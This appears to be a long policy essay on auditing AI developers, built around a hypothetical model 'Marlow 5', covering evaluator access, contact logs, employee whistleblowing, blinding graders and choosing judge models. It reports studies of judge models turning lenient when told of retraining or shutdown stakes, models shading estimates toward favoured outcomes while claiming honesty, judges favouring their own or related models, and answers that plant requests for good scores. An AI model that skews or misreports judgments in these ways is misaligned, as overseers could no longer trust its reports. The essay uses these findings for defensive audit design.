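| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Strongest internal models and non-public information from four developers | No approval; each company could redact its non-public information or leave silently |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
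| METR's report on Anthropic, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Anthropic's first tier | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval; redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier | Close to that of internal risk teams | Similar to the second tier |
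| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's June post but not its May report. Readers therefore learn little about who controlled a report's text from the evaluator's name on it, so each report needs to state its own terms.

### Embedded evaluators and the limits of a log

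A complete contact log works for a six-week audit with two contacts on each side, but not for evaluators with desks inside the company. If each member of a team of six has ten conversations a day with the developer's staff for 80 working days, the team will have 4,800 conversations. Logging them at five minutes each would take 400 hours, about a tenth of the team's working time.

Requiring employees to file a note after every exchange with an embedded evaluator would also lead to fewer exchanges, and the evaluators would lose the main benefit of being there. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Much of what embedded evaluators learn is not addressed to them, such as planning documents, complaints overheard at lunch and jokes about particular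 safety problems.

The log can be limited to arguments about the verdict, refusals of access, and any conversation about money or future work. Software can record which files and systems the evaluators open. The overseer should hold that record, because a developer who saw it would learn what the evaluators suspect.

Dated judgments can partly replace the missing entries. Every Friday, each evaluator writes down a provisional verdict, their confidence in it and the main evidence, and sends them to the overseer. If the lead evaluator rates a risk as high for six weeks and as moderate in the seventh, the overseer can ask what changed. A new test result would be a good answer. If the evaluator has no good answer, the overseer looks at that week's meetings.

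Weekly judgments reveal sudden changes but not a gradual growth in sympathy for the company staff who work alongside the evaluators. A reviewer who has never worked inside the company could read the evidence and write a separate verdict before seeing the team's. Current confidentiality rules may prevent this. Clubic reports that at Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The contract would have to give at least one outside reviewer access to the evidence.

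Random checks would also help. Suppose the overseer picks a tenth of the working days and asks both sides about every conversation on those days. If Marlow privately argued its case on five days, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If honest answers then revealed these conversations, a penalty of about 2.4 times Marlow's gain would deter them. People may lie or forget, so the real chance of discovery would be lower.

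### The dismissals at OpenAI

Restrictions on who may talk to evaluators can also silence the developer's staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, gives the accounts of both the company and the researchers.

Balesni, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify a message or put anything in writing. Wang wrote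 that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI replied that all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

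The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employee can work closely with evaluators and also mishandle documents, and a company can use a real breach as a pretext. The case also doesn't show that control of channels silenced anyone, since the three spoke publicly after losing their jobs. Their claim that the dismissals frightened former colleagues is plausible but hard to verify from outside. Evaluators could test it by reporting how many employees approached them each month. A fall from twelve to three after a dismissal would suggest fear, though it could also mean that the investigation was ending.

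The case shows how vague rules affect the people who handle contact. Korbak had the kind of job that a named channel creates. If his account is accurate, he lost it over communications that nobody identified, and his successor can't know which messages are safe to send. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company still can't convince its staff of that without revealing confidential details. A recorded channel would help in either case, because an overseer could read the messages and report whether they broke a written rule.

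OpenAI's November terms came only weeks later and require Apollo to involve the company when an employee outside the approved list makes contact. An employee who had followed the dismissals would have good reason to say nothing.

### A route for employees

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Marlow's agreement should go further and let any employee contact the auditor about safety without asking permission. Marlow would promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against anyone who does so. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 already forbids companies from impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not cover messages to a private auditor, so Marlow would have to accept a similar duty by contract.

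Any contact between employees and the auditor must take place outside Marlow's systems, because the company can read its own email and monitor its laptops. The auditor could offer a phone number and a web form that employees can use from home. Employees may describe what they know and say where the evidence is, but they should not copy the model or its source code. The auditor records the conversation in the overseer's sealed file, then looks for the same facts through its normal access. If it finds them, it can publish them without revealing that an employee came forward.

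Private interviews with randomly selected employees would help hide the source. Suppose the auditor interviews 30 people drawn at random and one who asked to talk. Marlow may learn all 31 names, but it would have only about a 3% chance of identifying the source by guessing at random. An employee who has already complained in public would be easier to identify.

For a year after the evaluation, Marlow should give the overseer written reasons before dismissing anyone who worked with the auditor as a named contact. For everyone else, the overseer can check a dismissal against the sealed file without telling Marlow whether the person appears in it. Marlow could still dismiss an employee who sold secrets to a competitor, but it would have to state what the employee did.

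Marlow might also misuse the whistleblower route. A loyal manager could pose as a whistleblower and tell the auditor in confidence how careful the company is. The exemption should therefore cover only warnings about Marlow. Praise goes into the ordinary log as a merits communication, with the caller's name.

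## Hiding the developer's identity and the stakes from graders

A biologist who scores Marlow 5's answers may favour Marlow even if the company never contacts her. She may like its chatbot, or hope that a good result will bring her contractor more work. When she can't tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, she marks it as a failure, which makes Marlow 5 look safer. She would sincerely deny having favoured anyone, and the contact log would not mention her.

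Blinding works even when nobody is trying to influence the grader, because her opinion of a developer can't affect her scores if she doesn't know who made the model. It also makes deliberate influence harder, because she can't seek the favour of a company she can't identify.

An auditor has to blind graders before they start because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably correct the bias that results from a lack of blinding.

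Hiding the test from the developer is a different safeguard. In July the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Secret data stops developers from training their models on the questions, but graders can still know whose answers they are scoring.

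### What to hide, and where it leaks

Graders should not know who made the model, which model it is, what will follow from the score or what result the sponsor hopes for. The model's name can influence even a grader who has already guessed the developer. A grader who knows that the model is Marlow 5, the repaired version of Marlow 4, will expect fewer dangerous answers and may find fewer.

| Fact | Where it leaks | Hiding it from people | Hiding it from a judge model |
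|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Confidentiality agreements, logos, answers in which the model names its maker | Name only the auditor in the paperwork; replace company names in answers with a neutral word | Make the same replacements, and remove the name from the prompt |
| Model and version | File names, column headings, dates | Give each answer a random code | Use the same codes, and keep the key outside any folder the judge can open |
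| Consequences of the score | Job advertisements, briefings, the pass mark, running totals | Describe the scoring task and not the decision that depends on it | Delete any sentence about release, retraining or shutdown |
| Sponsor's hopes | Conversations with the sponsor, one-sided examples in the scoring guide | Send every grader the same written briefing | Keep letters, earlier reports and press releases out of the material the judge reads |

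Blinding complicates checks for conflicts of interest, since a grader cannot declare a tie to a company she doesn't know she is assessing. The auditor can ask every grader about ties to all the large developers and then, without giving a reason, exclude anyone with a tie to the developer being assessed.

If every answer comes from one model, graders may also work out which company is about to launch a model. The auditor can prevent this by mixing in answers from other models and from people. Suppose the biologists have 2,000 Marlow answers to score and the auditor adds 1,000 others. This raises the grading bill by half, but if specialists have already established which of the added answers would work, the auditor can also use them to see how strict the panel is.

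### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

The best evidence on human graders comes from clinical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome. One set knew which patients had received the treatment and the other did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials, covering 4,391 patients in total. The assessors answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wound had healed, and most of these required judgment.

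The researchers compared the odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. In these trials, an odds ratio is the odds of treatment failure in the experimental group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the treatment effect by 36%.

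Suppose blinded assessors find that treatment failed in 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 controls. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43. If unblinded assessors judged the controls the same way, an odds ratio of 0.43 would mean they reported about 30 failures among the treated patients instead of 40.

In the actual trials, a few verdicts produced the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients was enough to remove the difference in a typical trial. An AI audit with a pass mark could be just as sensitive. If a blind panel finds that Marlow 5 passes 52 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a panel that knows the maker marks three of those passes as failures, the score falls to 49. If the pass mark lies between those scores, the panels reach opposite conclusions about the model despite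 agreeing on 97 tasks.

An audit of a single model has no control group, so the number of failures that assessors missed is a better comparison than the odds ratio. Unblinded assessors recorded 984 treatment failures, 26% fewer than the 1,335 recorded by blinded assessors. The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but more so about the patients who received the new treatment.

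A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, in which assessors scored outcomes such as the severity of wrinkles or angina. Unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found. The confidence interval for the 68% figure is wide, from 14% to 230%.

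Training graders until they agree with one another doesn't prevent bias, because they can all share it. The most biased trial in the 2013 review, which tested a wrinkle filler, used a scale with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In that trial, the unblinded assessor was an investigator who had treated the patients and saw them in person, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. Some of the difference may come from the photographs rather than from the lack of blinding. In the six trials where both sets of assessors used the same procedure, the gap was only 0.09 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero.

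Later research also points to a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies covering 83 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The ratio was 0.86, an exaggeration of 14%, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports no average difference in studies that analysed objective and subjective outcomes together. The bias appears mainly where assessors must use judgment.

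These results should therefore apply best to graders who judge unclear material, such as a biologist deciding whether a vague protocol would work. They are much less relevant to multiple-choice answers that software can mark. The average bias may also be smaller in AI grading, because some of the clinical assessors had treated the patients they judged, whereas a contractor's biologist may not care who made the model.

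The bias could also run against the developer. A biologist who distrusts AI companies might mark a model's doubtful instructions as workable. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. In their 2012 review, they advise against using their average estimate of the bias as a correction factor, because neither its size nor its direction can be predicted in a single trial, so an auditor who skips blinding can't correct for it by adjusting the score afterwards.

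### Telling a judge model what is at stake

A judge model's instructions may mention what will happen to the model it judges. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether this changes the judge's verdicts. They collected 1,520 responses to questions from three standard test sets and kept the responses fixed throughout. These included safe responses, refusals, openly harmful responses and borderline ones, such as a description of which household chemicals react dangerously that left out the safety advice.

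Three judge models labelled each of the 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, producing 18,240 judgments. The neutral version told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. Each of the other three added a short note saying that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

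The largest shift the researchers highlight came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It labelled 33.1% of one set of borderline responses as unsafe under the neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when the note mentioned millions of users. The researchers had expected that note to make judges stricter. The threat of permanent withdrawal changed the model's rate on the same responses by only 2.3 points.

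DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the consequences and found none. They concluded that an overseer who reads a judge's reasoning would miss the bias.

The headline shift is one of 72 results, one for each combination of judge, note, type of response and safety test set. The paper counts 58 of them as lenient, but that includes results with no shift. Its detailed tables show 46 results that shifted towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and ten with no shift. Even without those ten, that is more leniency than chance would be likely to produce.

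The 72 results are not independent, because the three notes share one neutral run for each judge and type of response. If that run happened to be strict, all three notes would appear to make the judge more lenient. The researchers did not repeat the neutral run, which would have shown how much verdicts vary when nothing changes. They also did not test a note of similar length about something irrelevant, so some of the shift may be a reaction to any extra paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT".

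The pattern also differs between the two safety test sets. On HarmBench, 30 results were more lenient and three were stricter, while on WildGuard, 16 were more lenient and 13 were stricter. The average shift across all 72 results in the detailed tables is 1.6 percentage points, about half the average in the paper's summary. In 21 of the 46 lenient results, the responses were safe answers or refusals, so the more lenient judge was more accurate.

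The 72 results exclude the third test set, MT-Bench, which consists of general questions. On MT-Bench, one judge became up to 12.5 points more lenient on flawed answers but up to 11.3 points stricter on refusals. A bias towards leniency alone would not explain the stricter grading of refusals.

The finding about hidden reasoning is weaker still. The search looked for 14 words and phrases, so it would have missed a judge that wrote "this model could be punished". The list also included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Finding none of them may mean that the search was not working properly. The paper reports 4,560 traces, but its results table for this judge accounts for only 3,460 judgments.

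The three judges are open models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. *Context Over Content* therefore gives some reason to think that stakes can change a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

Better evidence that stakes affect newer models comes from a task that isn't grading. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs the researchers swapped the causes. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without a bet, so an unaffected model would give an estimate on the "good" side half the time.

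Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that would benefit the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its estimate was honest.

In another version, the estimate decided only whether the user or the user's friend would pick the charity. Claude models still leaned towards the result that let the user pick, though less strongly. This is a reason to hide both the sponsor's hopes and the consequences of the score from a judge model.

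The researchers developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly. Estimating giraffe spots also leaves far more room for adjustment than checking an answer against a scoring guide. But a judge told that Marlow 5 fails the audit at 50%, and given the running total, is in much the same position as a model told the threshold of a bet. Removing the pass mark and the total from the judge's instructions has no downside.

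### Model names beside the answers

*Value Leakage* also includes an experiment on grading. The researchers gave AI agents a spreadsheet of questions, each with four answers, and asked them to pick the best one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to claude-opus-3, claude-haiku-3.5, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. A grader that ignored the names would choose the answer under each name about 25% of the time.

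The main graders were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Each judged 2,500 everyday questions and 2,500 mathematical proofs. Both chose answers more often when the label named a more capable model. On the proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled claude-opus-3 in 37% of cases and the answer labelled gpt-4o in 26%. If only chance were at work, a label's share of 2,500 choices would rarely be more than two percentage points from 25%.

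Each agent also preferred its own company's larger model to the rival's on the everyday questions, but Codex chose the two larger models equally often on the proofs. The agents' preference for their own company's models was weaker than their preference for capable models.

These preferences don't prove loyalty to a company. Claude Opus 4.7 rated claude-opus-3 above gpt-4o at proofs when the researchers asked it directly, so its 37% may reflect a belief about ability. That belief can't explain the everyday questions, where both graders preferred their own company's model despite rating the rival slightly higher. A third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured the Anthropic labels although none of the labels named a Qwen model. A name should not affect the score for any reason, so an auditor doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

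The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary audit. One model wrote all four answers, so they were often close in quality and the name could act as a tie-breaker. A grader deciding whether an answer contains a specific dangerous step has less discretion.

Betley and colleagues then tried two instructions on the everyday questions. Telling the agents to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed it in both. The second instruction kept the names out of what the agents read, without leaving them to decide what fairness required. An auditor can go further and delete the column of names before the agent starts.

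The researchers checked 1,500 runs, including those of the Qwen agent, and found no visible comment suggesting that the names had affected the agents' judgments. They did not check the agents' private reasoning or tool use, which might have revealed more. Still, an auditor who reads only a judge's explanations would have no warning of any such effect.

Hiding the developer's identity from a grader is a separate precaution from choosing which company supplies the grader, because a grader from a neutral company can still react to a developer's name. In another of the tasks, Claude models gave more favourable forecasts when the user mentioned Anthropic, GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

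### Style, deep access and context

An answer's style can reveal which developer's model wrote it, even after the auditor has removed every name. Models often differ in how they open an answer, use headings or phrase a refusal. Medical images can similarly reveal which treatment a patient received. In two reviews, Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which ceramic material visible on X-rays revealed the treatment. They also cite a study that digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and the changes did not make quality ratings less reliable.

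An auditor can hide some of a model's style by standardising headings, bullet points and greetings. Asking another AI model to rewrite the answers would hide more, but the rewrite could also correct a wrong temperature or drop a dangerous step, and the graders would then be scoring a different answer. For laboratory instructions, changing only the formatting is safer, though some graders will recognise the model.

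The auditor can measure how many graders work out who the developer is. *Study Protocol* describes a trial of a treatment for slipped discs in which the assessors will guess at the end which treatment each patient received. The researchers will then compare the share of correct guesses with the 50% expected by chance. Another measure, the Bang index, is 0 when assessors do no better than chance and 1 when they always guess correctly. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, the index was 0.09 for patients who received the real treatment and −0.10 for the controls, so the assessors' guesses were close to chance.

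Suppose the auditor mixes equal numbers of answers from four developers and collects 200 guesses about who made them. Chance alone would give about 50 correct guesses, and would give 70 or more only about once in a thousand times. A result that high suggests that the blinding failed, but graders could also guess well without recognising anything if they assume that the best answers come from the most famous company and are right about that. The auditor should therefore ask each grader which clue they used, but only after the scoring, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues.

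Nobody can hide the developer's identity from an auditor with deep access. The METR researchers at Anthropic know which company they are in and could not assess its internal monitoring otherwise. The auditor can still divide the work. The team with access chooses the tasks and runs the model, and people outside the company score copies of the outputs that carry a code instead of the developer's name. This works for answers to biology questions but not for internal documents, because anonymising them would remove most of what matters in them.

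The people who write the conclusions can also commit to their wording in advance. Before anyone matches the scores to the models, Marlow's auditor could write one conclusion for a result above the 50% line and another for a result below it. The choice between "substantial" and "moderate" would then depend on the score, and the auditor would have to record a reason for any later change.

Graders need context that points to the developer for some judgments. For example, a grader can't decide whether Marlow 5 followed Marlow's rules without reading them. The auditor can remove the company's name from the rules, although a distinctive rule may still identify the company. If a grader needs to know that the model will serve children or run without supervision, the auditor can say so without naming the product.

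Telling graders that a mistake could release a dangerous model may make them more careful, but it may also make them reluctant to be the ones who stop a launch. In *Context Over Content*, the note about millions of users made judges slightly more lenient on average. The scoring guide is a better place to ask for caution. It could tell graders to mark doubtful instructions as workable, whichever model wrote them.

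### Checklist for a blind grading run

1. Before collecting any answers, fix the scoring guide, the pass mark and the method for settling disagreements between graders. Give dated copies to the overseer.
2. Appoint a key holder, who alone can match codes to models. The key holder does not score answers, write the verdict or discuss results with the developer.
3. Ask graders about their ties to all the large developers, and leave out those with a relevant tie without telling them which one it was.
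4. Remove names, logos, dates and hidden file data from the answers. Search the text for places where the model names itself or its maker, and keep the originals with a list of every change.
5. Standardise the formatting. Have a specialist compare a sample with the originals to confirm that no technical content has changed.
6. Mix in answers from other models and from people, including some of known quality, and shuffle the order separately for each grader.
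7. Read everything a grader will see, from the job advertisement to the judge model's full prompt. Delete anything about the sponsor's hopes or the consequences of the score.
8. Give an AI agent a folder that contains only the questions, the coded answers and the scoring guide. Block its access to the internet and to notes from earlier runs.
9. Answer graders' questions in writing, and send the same answer to all of them.
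10. If a grader learns who made an answer, record how it happened and give the answer to someone else. Keep both scores.
11. When scoring ends, ask the human graders to guess the maker of a sample of answers, say how sure they are and name the clue they used.
12. Lock the scores and write the alternative conclusions before the key holder releases the key. Record the date of any later change and the reason for it.
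13. State in the report which people and models were blind, what they did not know, how often they guessed correctly and which parts of the evaluation nobody could blind.

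## Choosing and checking a judge model

Blinding keeps Marlow's name from the judge, but somebody still has to choose the judge model. The auditor can ask a biologist about her employers and shares, and the equivalent question for a judge model is who built it. Its developer may be Marlow, a rival, or a company whose model helped to train Marlow 5.

A judge model also takes its standards from a grading prompt, the written instructions that accompany each answer. Anyone with access to the software can change a sentence of that prompt between runs without the graders or readers noticing. The judge reads the instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so it may also obey a request for a good score in the answer that a biologist would recognise as planted.

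### Whose model to use

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question, with no labels showing which model wrote which. The study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven judges. A model that writes good answers doesn't look biased on this measure, because the other judges rank those answers highly too.

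Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model. Counting wins would have made Claude Opus 5 look more biased, because it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the other judges also ranked those answers highly, so its gap was only 0.97 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little against self-preference.

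Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so nobody can yet tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own work or the other judges underrate it. A model may write long, cautious answers and reward the same qualities when it judges. That is still a problem for an auditor, because the ranking depends on who supplied the judge.

Stricter scoring criteria don't eliminate self-preference in judge models. In Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 judges applied yes-or-no criteria that software could verify, such as whether a program passed a particular test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, though such mistakes were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a medical test with criteria that left more room for opinion, GPT-5 gave itself about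 4 extra points out of 100. The two Llama models showed no self-preference on that test.

Some of the measured self-preference comes from judges that can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose the other model's wrong answer just as often, self-preference could not be the reason. They reran four earlier studies with this check and found that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. A large bias remained in a few cases. One Gemma model had chosen its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

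*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference under blind conditions on a task with no correct answer. But judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

These findings conflict less than they seem. The correction by Roytburg and colleagues applies to studies that count how often a judge favors its own wrong answers, while Ansari and colleagues compared different judges on the same answer. The size of the bias is uncertain and varies widely between models, but an auditor can avoid much of the risk by choosing a judge from another developer.

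Choosing an independent judge means excluding the developer's whole model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of openly available models to compare pairs of answers, with no judge scoring its own. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. An auditor could easily mismeasure this bias by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen appeared strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge showed that both families got the same lift of 7.6 points from a judge of their own family.

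Self-preference in a Marlow judge could help or hurt Marlow, depending on the test. In the biology audit, passes count as evidence of danger, so a judge that overrated Marlow 5's answers would make the model look more dangerous. On a test of helpfulness, the same bias would improve the model's sales.

An outside judge has drawbacks too. Marlow's own model may be the most capable one available, and a rival's model belongs to a company that gains if Marlow does badly. If the auditor uses a rival's hosted service, it must also send the rival Marlow 5's most dangerous answers. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can run on the auditor's own computers, though it may judge less well.

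The auditor can test the candidates on answers of known quality before choosing. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to decide whether AI-written reviews had spotted errors planted in scientific papers. They chose OpenAI's o3, which was right 99.9% of the time on papers with no planted error but recognised only 86.8% of correct detections. Both kinds of error can affect an audit's result. If 52 of Marlow 5's 100 answers would work and the judge recognised 86.8% of them, it would report about 45, putting the model below the 50% line.

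### When the judge's relatives trained the model

A judge from another company may still have ties to Marlow 5. Developers often train a new model on text from other models, and it picks up some of their tendencies. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model because that model was trained on output from the judge or a related model.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They paired the students and had their teachers judge which one answered better. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, so a student that won half its comparisons on average would win about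 62% under its own teacher and 38% under the other.

The effect varied between pairs of models and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also weakened when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher instead of the teacher itself, and to 2.8% when it was a more distant relative.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether an answer looks familiar is no safeguard. However, a simple text classifier identified which student wrote each answer with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test, removing stylistic habits reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

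Leakage rose with the share of AI-written training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold. An auditor can't measure that share from outside. The contract should therefore require Marlow to list the models whose answers or scores it used in training, and the auditor should avoid judges from those families. If a developer has used data from every major company, there may be no unrelated judge, and the auditor would have to choose the least related one and rely more on human checks. A developer may also not know where all its data came from, since AI models now produce much of the text on the web.

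A judge might also pass traits to a model through its choices alone. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of a small Qwen model, a student and a judge. The student wrote five sequences of numbers for each prompt. The researchers told the judge that it loved a certain animal and calculated how this instruction changed the probability it gave each sequence. They then trained the student to prefer the sequence with the largest relative increase to the one with the smallest.

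The numbers had nothing to do with animals. But on 96% of later questions about its favourite animal, the student leaned towards lions more than an untreated comparison model did. The figure was 80% for cats. For pandas it was only 44%, so there was no effect.

The result did not hold under realistic conditions. The experiment used the judge's internal probabilities, whereas judges normally read two answers and name the better one. When the researchers had the judge choose in words, a student trained on its choices favoured cats on 82% of questions, but a student trained on the opposite choices favoured them on 100%. If the choices had carried a real signal, the two kinds of training would have shifted the student's preference in opposite directions.

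The study is therefore a warning about a possible channel, but only weak evidence that it operates with ordinary judges. It has little bearing on a single audit, because the judge's verdicts on Marlow 5 aren't used to train a model. If Marlow used them to train Marlow 6, the judge could influence the new model through this channel, and the training would also fit the model to the auditor's judge. The auditor can prevent both problems by giving Marlow descriptions of the failures and forbidding it to train on the individual scores.

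### Whether to fix the version

Companies update and retire models on their own schedule. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5. If a judge changes during an audit, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

Fixing the version prevents this, but a hosted model can change even if its name doesn't. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. The safest option is an open-weight model, because the auditor can keep the files.

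With a hosted judge, the auditor can rescore the same 50 stored answers every morning to detect changes in the model. If an update alters one verdict in 20, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will change (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Some verdicts vary from run to run even without an update, so the auditor should first repeat the check several times to learn how many changes are normal.

If a judge stays in use for two years, Marlow can study it and train its models to score well with it, and better judges will appear in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to fix the judge for one evaluation and review the choice before the next. When the auditor switches judges, it should score the stored Marlow 5 answers with both, so that readers can tell whether a difference between Marlow 5 and Marlow 6 comes from the models or from the change of judge.

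### Who writes and publishes the grading prompt

The auditor should write the prompt with its biologists. Marlow can comment on a draft through the logged channel, since it may notice ambiguous criteria, but it should not have access to the final prompt or the software that sends it.

Some wording leaves more room for bias. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that deduct points and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals, and comparatively little on whether an answer followed instructions. Removing the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias. "The answer gives the correct incubation temperature" is therefore a better criterion than "the answer would be useful to a novice".

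The auditor should also check whether the judge favors long answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even among answers to the same question. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so the auditor should have specialists check some long answers that score well. When a judge compares two answers, its choice can also depend on their order. In the experiments by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. The auditor should run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

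Whoever revises the prompt could keep rewording it until Marlow 5 gets the score they want. To prevent this, the auditor should refine the prompt on one set of answers and use a separate set for the final result.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a skewed instruction and repeat the scoring, but it also lets developers learn what the judge rewards. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting scientific papers without changing their content raised their scores from AI reviewers by 0.45 points on average. The overseer already holds a dated copy of the prompt, so the auditor can wait to publish it with the report, which avoids most of this risk. For the next evaluation, the auditor can keep the criteria but change the questions. A biology prompt may need redactions, because a detailed list of correct steps would help an attacker.

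The published prompt is useful only if the judge received it unchanged. The auditor should therefore save the full text of every request and reply, and the overseer should compare a random sample with the dated copy.

### Several judges from different makers

A panel of judges from different companies makes it harder for any one company to determine the result. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. In experiments by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

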